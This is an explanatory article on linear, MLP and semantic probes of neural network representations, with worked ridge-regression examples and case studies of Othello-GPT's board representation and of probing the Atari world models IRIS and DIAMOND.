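# Linear and semantic probes on the representations of predictive and video models

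## What a probe is and how one is trained on a predictive model

A probe is a small statistical model used to detect information about a concept inside a larger neural network. A researcher keeps the large network's weights fixed, runs it on many inputs, and records the intermediate values it computes. The researcher then trains the probe to use those values to predict a fact about each input, such as where a ball is, which way it moves, or whether the event on screen is physically possible. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training set, the recorded values carry information about the concept, but researchers disagree about how much more can be concluded.

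In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and called them probes. They compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces it to two studies of language from 2015, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

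Researchers have since applied probes to predictive models, which learn by predicting what comes next or what is hidden, such as moves in a game, frames of a video, or features of those frames. A predictive model used to simulate an environment is called a world model. Training doesn't give the network labels for properties such as the position of a ball in a video. If a probe can still recover the ball's position from the network's representations, the network may have learned to compute it because prediction required it, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the representations.

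### Where the hidden states are

A hidden state is the vector, or set of vectors, that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a transformer that predicts the next token (such as a word or a move in a board game), each position in the sequence has its own vector, which every layer updates. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides such a network at a chosen vector h into an upstream part, which computes h from the input, and a downstream part, which computes the output from h. Any network can be divided this way.

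Video generators produce pixels, or a compressed code for pixels. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and run one network repeatedly, removing a little noise on each pass. So each hidden state belongs to a denoising step as well as a layer and a position in the clip. On the first passes the input is nearly all noise, so there is little of the scene to encode. By the last passes the picture is almost finished, and a probe that locates the ball may only be reading its position from the picture. Without the layer and the step, a probing result on a diffusion model is hard to interpret.

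Other predictive models never produce pixels at all. V-JEPA (the letters stand for video joint-embedding predictive architecture) forecasts features. As *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) describes it, a context encoder f turns the visible part x of a clip into features, a predictor g forecasts the features of the hidden part y, and a target encoder f̄, whose weights are a slow moving average of f's weights, supplies the right answers. Training minimises the distance

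‖ g(f(x), δy) − stopgrad( f̄(y) ) ‖₁

where δy gives the positions of the missing regions in space and time, and "stopgrad" means that no learning signal flows back into the target encoder. The later V-JEPA 2 keeps this method and updates the settings.

How to interpret a probe's result depends on whether the probe is applied to the encoder or the predictor. The encoder computes a frame's features from that frame, so finding the ball's position in them is evidence about perception. The predictor computes a hidden frame's features from other frames, so a ball position found in them must be an inference or a forecast.

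### CLIP and DINO

CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. This places images and text in a single space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words for it. Any phrase can then serve as a readout by embedding it and measuring its similarity to the image's features. A classifier built from such phrases is linear, as Radford and colleagues point out, so it amounts to a linear probe that needs no training of its own. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, this text-based classifier matched a linear classifier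 fitted to 16 labelled examples per class on the same features. On most datasets it fell 10 to 25 percentage points short of a linear classifier trained on all the labels, so a failed text query is weak evidence that the features lack the concept.

DINO learns from images alone, without text or labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of one image. The teacher is a moving average of the student. It receives only the two large crops, while the student also receives several small ones, so the student has to produce from a small part of a dog roughly what the teacher produces from most of it. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, keep both networks from collapsing to the same answer for every image.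 The resulting features encode the layout of a scene and the boundaries of its objects. With no further training, a vote among the nearest stored features classified 78.3% of ImageNet images correctly. DINO is convenient as a readout because it gives one vector per image patch. *DINOv3* (2025) tests the frozen patch vectors of a later version with linear heads for depth and for segmentation, which labels each region by what it shows.

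A semantic probe takes its target or its readout from the features of a pretrained model such as CLIP or DINO. A researcher can fit a linear map from a video model's hidden states to CLIP features and then query the mapped features with phrases. If the video model already predicts DINO features, a depth head trained on real DINO features can be applied to the predicted ones. Either way, the result depends partly on what CLIP or DINO encodes. A good depth map from predicted DINO features shows that the prediction preserved DINO's information about depth, which is a weaker claim than that the predictive model computes depth.

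### From clips to training pairs

In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two video encoders of identical design, each with 4.9 million parameters, on clips of Walker, a simulated walking body that a reinforcement-learning agent controls. They trained one as an autoencoder, with a decoder that reconstructs the pixels, and the other with the V-JEPA objective. Their probe maps an encoder's features for an 8-frame clip to 24 numbers that describe the body's orientations, velocities and height in the final frame.

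To train a probe, researchers first freeze the encoder, so that the probe's learning signal cannot change the representations it is meant to measure. They then collect pairs (h, y) of a hidden state and a label. Kosova and Croce took 12 clips from each of 4,165 trajectories that neither encoder had trained on, which gave 49,980 pairs, and used the true body state from the simulator as the label. Real video has no simulator, so its labels have to come from human annotators or another model. Because the encoder is frozen, it needs to process the data only once. *CanViT* (2026), for example, computes all features and stores them on disk before probe training begins.

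The next choice is how to turn the encoder's tokens into the probe's input vector, h. The Walker encoder cuts a clip into four groups of two frames and each group into 49 patches, which makes 196 tokens, and it reduces every token to six small integers. Kosova and Croce laid these end to end, so h has 196 × 6 = 1,176 entries and each number's position in h shows which token it came from. This is impractical for larger encoders. Sixteen frames at 256 × 256 pixels, in two-frame patches 16 pixels wide, give 2,048 tokens, and at 1,024 numbers per token the flattened vector has over two million entries. The common remedy is mean pooling. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), a study of driving video, averages all of V-JEPA 2's tokens for a clip into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Averaging can blur the spatial detail that a position probe needs. Alain and Bengio met the same problem of size in early layers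 with millions of features. Besides pooling, they suggest using a fixed random subset of the features, and they warn that a probe with too many inputs may overfit.

Researchers split the data into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty strength or the layer, and compute the final score on the test set. If they pick the best of 24 layers by test score and then report that score, the model looks better than it is.

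The training and test sets must not share a video, trajectory or scene. Two frames of a video a fifteenth of a second apart have almost the same pixels, hidden state and label. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible probe can recognise the video and return the label it learned for the training frame, and the test score then measures memorisation.

In the Walker data, twelve 8-frame clips would fill 96 of a trajectory's 100 frames, so the clips will overlap unless they are deliberately laid end to end. With a random 70/30 split by clip, the chance that a held-out clip has none of the other 11 clips from its trajectory in the training set is 0.3¹¹, about two in a million. Kosova and Croce report a 70/30 split of the clips, but not whether they kept each trajectory's clips together. Leakage between the training and held-out sets probably accounts for little of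 their scores, because a linear probe with 1,177 parameters per output has little capacity to memorise 35,000 clips. Any effect would tend to favour the autoencoder, which keeps more of the pixel detail that distinguishes one trajectory from another.

### The linear probe and R²

A linear probe predicts ŷ = Wh + b. For the Walker probe W has 24 rows and 1,176 columns. When the target is a quantity, the usual way to fit W is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Subtract the training means from the hidden states and labels, stack them as the rows of matrices H and Y, and minimise

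‖Y − HWᵀ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)Wᵀ = HᵀY, and hence the closed form

Wᵀ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY,  b = ȳ − W h̄

where ȳ and h̄ are the means subtracted at the start. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when h has more entries than there are examples. Any λ above zero repairs that. The penalty shrinks the weights most along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, where a fit would mostly chase noise. Validation data choose λ, typically from a grid of powers of ten.

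The score is R², the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with both sums, and here the mean ȳ too, taken over the test set. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always answers with the mean scores 0. A negative value means that the predictions are worse than that constant answer. This cannot happen to a least-squares fit with an intercept on its own training data, but it happens readily on new data.

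On Walker, probes reached an R² of 0.78 on the autoencoder's features and 0.47 on the V-JEPA features. Both are averages over the 24 state dimensions, so they don't show how much R² varies between dimensions. A probe could average 0.47 by scoring 0.94 on half the dimensions and 0 on the other half.

### A ridge probe worked by hand

In an example with three training clips, each hidden state has two entries and there is one label, such as the body's forward speed relative to its average. The means have already been subtracted.

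| Clip | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −5 |

HᵀH is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and HᵀY is (9, 6). Without a penalty, the weights solve 2w₁ + w₂ = 9 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 6, so w = (4, 1). This probe reproduces all three labels exactly, but it would do so for any labels, because two weights and an intercept can always fit three points like these.

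Setting λ = 2 adds 2 to each diagonal entry. The equations become 4w₁ + w₂ = 9 and w₁ + 4w₂ = 6, whose solution is w = (2, 1). The predictions for the training clips are now 2, 1 and −3, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

We choose between the probes by comparing their squared error on two validation clips, one with h = (1, 1) and y = 4, and the other with h = (−1, 0) and y = −2. The unpenalised probe predicts 5 and −4, for a total squared error of 5. The ridge probe predicts 3 and −2, for a total of 1, so we choose λ = 2.

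The test clips, from another trajectory, are (2, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 1), with labels 3, 0 and −3. The labels have a mean of 0, so the denominator of R² is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. The ridge probe predicts 4, −1 and −1, so its squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and its R² is 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. The unpenalised probe, which fit the training clips perfectly, predicts 8, −1 and −3. Its squared error is 26 and its R² is −0.44, which is worse than predicting 0 for every clip.

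### Yes-or-no concepts, and probes with more capacity

For a concept with two values, such as possible or impossible, the linear probe becomes a logistic regression. It outputs a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with the same penalty λ‖w‖². With more than two classes the softmax function takes the place of this curve, which is the form Alain and Bengio used. No closed form exists, but the problem is convex, so there are no poor local minima in which the fit could get stuck.

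Accuracy is the share of correct answers. If 90% of clips show possible events, a probe that always answers "possible" is 90% accurate, so accuracy should be reported with the class balance. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose impossible clips are the positives, and two of them score 0.9 and 0.4 while two possible clips score 0.6 and 0.1. The impossible clip scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

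An MLP probe puts a nonlinear layer in between:

ŷ = W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

An MLP probe with 256 hidden units on the Walker features would have about 307,000 parameters, compared with 28,000 for the linear probe. It can decode a concept that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly, but it can also learn to compute the concept from other information in the hidden state.

An attentive probe keeps all the tokens h₁, …, h_L and learns where to look. In its simplest form a learned query vector q, of length m, assigns each token a weight,

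αⱼ = exp(q·Khⱼ/√m) / Σₗ exp(q·Khₗ/√m)

and a linear readout acts on the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼVhⱼ, where K and V are learned matrices. Practical versions are much bigger. The probe in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) has four transformer blocks with 16 attention heads each, and only the last block uses a learned query. The first three let the tokens exchange information, which is what the layers of the encoder itself do.

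*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the original V-JEPA paper, evaluates image models such as DINOv2 on video by encoding each frame separately and passing the tokens from all frames to an attentive probe. No single hidden state contains motion, so any sensitivity to motion comes from the probe comparing frames.

Even a linear probe can compute velocity if it receives flattened frames, because velocity is roughly a difference of positions and a difference is linear. Kosova and Croce encoded the same two frames with different frames before them, then divided the resulting shift in the features by the ordinary difference between neighbouring frame groups. For the second and third groups, this ratio was 0.11 and 0.04 in the Walker autoencoder, compared with 0.91 and 0.84 in the V-JEPA encoder. The autoencoder's tokens therefore encode their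 own two frames and almost nothing earlier, but its probe may still recover velocities by subtracting one group from another.

### Three baselines

A baseline is the same probe trained on something simpler than the model's hidden state, most obviously the raw input. If a linear probe on the pixels predicts the ball's position as well as a linear probe on layer 12 does, the network has not made the position easier to decode linearly at that layer.

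An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is a harder baseline to beat. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that the error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the random layers. Random features followed by a nonlinearity can help a linear classifier, so only the improvement over the untrained network can be attributed to learning.

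A probe can be tested separately from the network by shuffling the labels so that they no longer match the clips, then training the probe again. Any better-than-chance performance on the training clips is then memorisation, while better-than-chance performance on held-out clips suggests a data leak or a scoring mistake. Language researchers developed this idea into control tasks.

Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures what the hidden state adds for a probe that already has the baseline's features.

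Kosova and Croce report none of the three for the Walker probe. Their comparison doesn't really need them, since the two encoders share an architecture and an evaluation, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.47 is good evidence that reconstruction kept more linearly readable body state than prediction did. But the 0.47 alone doesn't show how much V-JEPA training contributed, because an untrained encoder might score 0.1 or 0.4.

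### Decodable, linearly accessible, used

People take a probe's success to support three claims about a concept, each stronger than the last. The concept is decodable if some readout of a stated kind predicts it from the hidden state on held-out data. It is linearly accessible if a linear probe can do this. The model uses it if changing the concept's encoding in the hidden state changes the model's output in the way the concept implies. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find much the same division in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, between representations as information, as usable and as used.

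Decodability alone reveals little about what a network has learned. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the ball than the pixels did, and a powerful enough readout would do at least as well on the raw video. But a network can change the format of the information so that a simpler readout can extract it. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that needs much further processing before a linear readout could extract it. Alain and Bengio measured this change in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Linear probes for the object's class erred on 99% of validation images at the input and on 31% after the last block, even though the last block held no more information about the class than the input.

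Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. According to Belinkov, some prefer the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) restates the opposing concern that a large probe learns the task itself. The disagreement is largely over what a probe should test. A complex probe is suited to testing whether the information is present at all, while a linear probe tests whether the network represents it in a form that is easy to extract.

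Neither probe can establish that a model uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the hidden states. The Walker encoders show a milder mismatch. Body state was more decodable from the autoencoder's features than from V-JEPA's, but forecasts made with the autoencoder's features degraded faster. Kosova and Croce trained a forecasting network on each encoder's features and ran it forward on its own outputs. Over 47 steps, the error grew on average to 8.0 times the one-step error with the autoencoder's features and to 6.5 times with V-JEPA's.

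Showing that a model uses a property that a probe can decode requires an intervention, which means editing the hidden state during a run. Such experiments on language models have had mixed results. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of singular and plural verbs by adjusting its hidden states along a probe's gradient. He also reports that Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes could decode very well and found that performance did not necessarily drop much.

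Harding turns these considerations into three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first. To test the second, Harding proposes editing the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain while probes for other properties are unaffected, then checking whether the output gets worse. A probe is plausible if it resembles what the downstream part of the network could compute. This is a principled reason to use linear probes where the downstream part is linear, but a weaker one in the early layers of a deep network. Leaving the other probes unaffected is hard in practice but essential, because almost any damage to a hidden state makes the output worse.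 Changing the property in a specific way gives stronger evidence, for example by moving the encoded ball from left to right and checking whether the predicted ball follows.

Misrepresentation is the least settled of the criteria. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates it with a small network in which one variable records whether two faces have the same expression. If someone sets the variable to "different" when both faces are smiling, the network gives the wrong answer because the variable is wrong. Harding wants the criterion because representation should explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and leaves the criterion out. For predictive models, the criterion still suggests an easy check once a probe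 exists, which is to collect the clips on which the model's forecast goes wrong and test whether the probe reads from the hidden state the same wrong position that the forecast implies.

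## The board inside a model that predicts Othello moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if doing so traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. The lists named the squares in the order of play and contained no board, colours or rules. The network has eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers at each move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained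 it without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and the error rate was 0.02%.

A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the legal moves seems to require keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the state of the board could be decoded from the model's hidden states.

### A linear probe that failed

The probes were trained to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The table gives the range of their error rates across the eight layers, both for this model and for a second one trained on about 112,000 championship games.

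| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| MLP | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

Probe capacity alone can't explain the MLP probe's success, because the same probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Always predicting "empty" is wrong for about 47% of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong for about 23.5%. The linear probe's best error rate was 20.4%, which suggests that it could identify occupied squares but could tell little about their colours. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

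### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe using black and white as the labels.

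An example shows how one labelling can be linear when the other is not. Let s be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| To move | Disc | s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

Suppose the hidden state is h = (s, t). A probe for mine or yours only needs to read s. A linear probe for colour needs weights that make w₁s + w₂t + b positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white rows require −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ − w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0, so no choice of weights and b satisfies all four inequalities.

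Colour is the product of s and t, which a linear probe cannot compute but an MLP probe can. For instance, max(0, s + t) + max(0, −s − t) equals 2 for both black rows and 0 for both white rows. The MLP probe that Li and colleagues used may itself have been computing colour from s and t.

A linear colour probe could still succeed if the network also stored the product along a separate direction, but the product would help little in predicting legal moves. As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, legality depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's.

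A linear probe may therefore fail because of the experimenter's choice of labels. Black and white are natural labels for a person looking at a board, but Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Their untrained-network baseline scored 34 to 37%, worse than always answering "empty", so it is hard to use. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a more demanding baseline, which predicts each square from simple facts about the move list, including who placed a disc there and how long ago, but does not work out which discs were flipped. It reached 80% accuracy for black/white labels and 81% for mine/yours labels. Garg's linear probes on the hidden states reached 74% and 99%, respectively. The black/white probe therefore did worse than a method that ignores flips, while the mine/yours probe must be reading something that reflects them.

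### Flipping one square

High accuracy shows that the board is linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues tested use with an intervention that later researchers adapted for models of chess and Atari games. For a white disc on E6, say, it works as follows:

1. Give the model a partial game, and work out from the rules which moves would be legal if the disc on E6 were black.
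2. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the hidden state x at the latest move.
3. Adjust x by gradient descent until the probe classifies E6 as black. Each step replaces x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board and α is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Run the next layer and make the same edit again, continuing to the last layer. The repetition matters because attention brings in unedited information from earlier moves. In one case that Li and colleagues illustrate, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.
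5. Take the model's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Count the legal moves that are missing and the illegal ones that are present.

Suppose a row contains, from left to right, an empty square, two of my discs, one of yours and an empty square. I can play at the right-hand end, where I would trap your disc, but not at the left. If an edit turns my left-hand disc into yours, I can legally play at either end. A model unaffected by the edit would leave out the left-hand end and rank an illegal move in its place, which counts as two errors.

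The edited model made an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues added the probe direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state at each layer instead of using gradient descent. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

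This is strong evidence that the model uses its board representation, because after each edit it predicted almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board. The unreachable boards also make memorisation an unlikely explanation, since no training game could have shown which moves are legal on them.

Despite this result, the model may use the board in only some layers, and it may also use other information. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained their own Othello model and found that edits to its board representation worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. Yet linear probes on the original network remain more than 99% accurate in its last layers. By that stage the model has probably computed the legal moves, so editing the board is too late to change its predictions.

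Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. They suggest that simpler computations may suffice when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model probably combines several methods.

Some readers drew much broader conclusions from the Othello work. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that it supports the view that large language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified claim that they understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the experiment shows more than a correlation that only researchers can access, but concludes only that the model uses a representation in the domain tested.

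### One board or many local rules

The main objection to the Othello result is that the model may have many local rules and no general procedure for tracking the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found several pieces of evidence for this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. For example, if a player has played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the early layers push the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player who moved, and later layers then have to correct it.

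Lin and colleagues found similar rules where the model selects its moves. Othello has 1,036 relevant patterns of discs that make a move legal. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. They could not rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

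Commenters on the post gave two replies. One was that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, an observer might see only unrelated rules. The other was that updating a board move by move takes up to 60 steps, while Othello-GPT has eight layers and can't feed its finished board for one move into the same layers for the next. Approximate rules that correct one another may be close to the best such a network can do.

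The objection is more convincing as an account of how the model computes the board than as an argument that it has no board. The pattern neurons respond to combinations of occupied squares and their owners, which is the information that the board probes decode. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. An intervention replaces the updated board, and the remaining layers respond correctly to the new one, whether they use one algorithm or many separate rules.

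Local rules give a reason to expect failures on unusual games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues of an Othello model trained on championship games. The model could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems, perhaps because random play exposes a network to many more situations in which a shortcut fails.

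### The same test under different rules

Several recent studies have repeated the probing result in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that linear mine/yours probes also work in models trained on several versions of the game at once. Cao and colleagues extended probing from the board to the rules. Their linear probe used the hidden state after a move to distinguish legal from illegal moves, with an AUC of 0.94. They did not test whether the model uses this information, leaving that to future work.

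Brodjian and colleagues asked whether decodability predicts whether an intervention will succeed. They trained separate networks of the same design on standard Othello and three simpler games. Two of the simpler games let a player place a disc next to any of their own discs, and two removed flipping, so a disc never changed colour.

The table shows how much of the error from a constant guess a linear probe removed, first when trained on the raw move list and then when trained on the model's hidden states. The last two columns score edits from −1, where the model's predictions still match the original board, to +1, where they match the altered one. A probe edit changes the hidden state until the linear probe's output matches the altered board. An inverse map is a small network trained to generate a hidden state from a board, and its output replaces the model's hidden state.

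| Game | Probe on moves | Probe on model | Probe edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Probes score highest on the last game, but edits to the model's representation work least well there. With standard placement and no flips, every match fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's location determines its colour. A probe learns this fixed pattern perfectly, even on an untrained network. The model does not need to represent colour separately from location, and editing the representation that the probe reads has no useful effect on the model's predictions.

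In the other game without flips, legal moves do depend on colour, yet the standard edits failed. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game rather than all points, its score rose to +0.86. An edit can therefore fail because of the editing method, much as a linear probe can fail because of the choice of label.

Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on simple videos in which two discs move at constant speed and each frame is a single row of pixels. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87, but editing along the probe directions did not move the predicted discs (score −0.10). The inverse map scored +0.59. They suggest that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines an image of the next one, without storing the discs' positions.

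## Ball and paddle positions inside two Atari simulators

Unlike Othello-GPT, which received each move as the name of a square, a network that simulates a video game has to find the ball and paddle in pixels. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear and MLP probes on two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, and concluded that both represent the game state in an approximately linear form and that the representations are "functionally used". The probes recovered the ball's horizontal position fairly well, but the baselines are faulty, and almost any edit would have passed the test of whether the networks use these representations.

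The two games are Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In Pong, the player and a computer opponent each use a paddle to hit a ball back and forth.

### IRIS and DIAMOND

Both networks simulate Atari games so that game-playing agents can train inside the simulation. An agent plays the real game for about two hours, and the network learns to simulate the game from recordings of that play.

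*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS. An encoder, the tokenizer, turns a 64 × 64 frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, each one of 512 codes. A ten-layer transformer, with 256 numbers in each hidden state, takes the tokens and the player's actions for up to 20 frames and predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time. A decoder turns the predicted tokens into a picture. The tokenizer learns only to reconstruct single frames, so anything IRIS learns about motion must be in the transformer.

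DIAMOND, the diffusion model in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), generates the next frame's pixels directly, without tokens. Its input is a stack of clean recent frames and a noisy version of the next one, and it removes the noise in three passes. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in stages to a coarse bottleneck and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage straight to the matching enlarging stage.

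### Labels from the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and each game stores the score and the positions of its objects in particular bytes. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' code to find these bytes for 22 games. A program can then read these bytes to label every frame exactly. They identified 35 variables for Breakout, and most of them record which bricks remain.

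Zhang used four labels per game and 10,000 frames from each game. Zhang trained a ridge probe, with the penalty λ fixed at 1, and an MLP probe at every layer. Both were scored by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and averages the results over the five choices of test set. The table gives R² on Breakout at whichever layer scored highest.

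| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
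| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across a width of 64 pixels, a probe's typical error would be 64 × √((1 − R²)/12) pixels. An R² of 0.85 would then mean an error of about 7 pixels, and 0.9994 an error of less than half a pixel. The R² of 0.58 for the ball's vertical position would mean an error of about 12 pixels.

Linear probes did better on Pong, with an R² of 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. On the same assumption, an R² of 0.97 corresponds to an error of about 3 pixels. But Micheli and colleagues show a Pong sequence in which IRIS, given two real frames and the player's actions, generated the rest with the ball in exactly the right place. The hidden states may therefore encode the ball's position more precisely than the linear probe can recover it. The MLP probe's R² of 0.995, an error of little more than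 a pixel, also suggests this.

### Paddle and score

A linear probe on the raw pixels already gets 0.9989 for the paddle and 0.9998 for the score, so we can learn almost nothing about either network from the near-perfect results for these two quantities.

A probe can get the score from the bricks, without using the digits on the screen. Each brick is worth a fixed number of points that depends on its row, so until the player clears the first wall, the score is the sum of the values of the missing bricks. A few pixels show whether a brick is missing, so a weighted sum of pixels gives the score.

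An R² of 1.0000 also doesn't show that the simulator keeps track of the score. Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and compared the frames that each generated. In IRIS's version of Breakout, the bricks and the score changed inconsistently between frames. In DIAMOND's version, the score reliably rose by 7 when the ball broke a red brick. Zhang's probes give both networks the same R², so they don't reveal this difference. The probe labels came from the console, so the frames were real and showed the score. A network can encode a score visible in its input without being able to maintain it in the frames it generates.

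### What the transformer adds

A linear probe on IRIS's tokenizer reaches an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the best transformer layer reaches 0.85. Nearly all of this accuracy therefore comes from the tokenizer, which learned to compress single frames without learning to predict.

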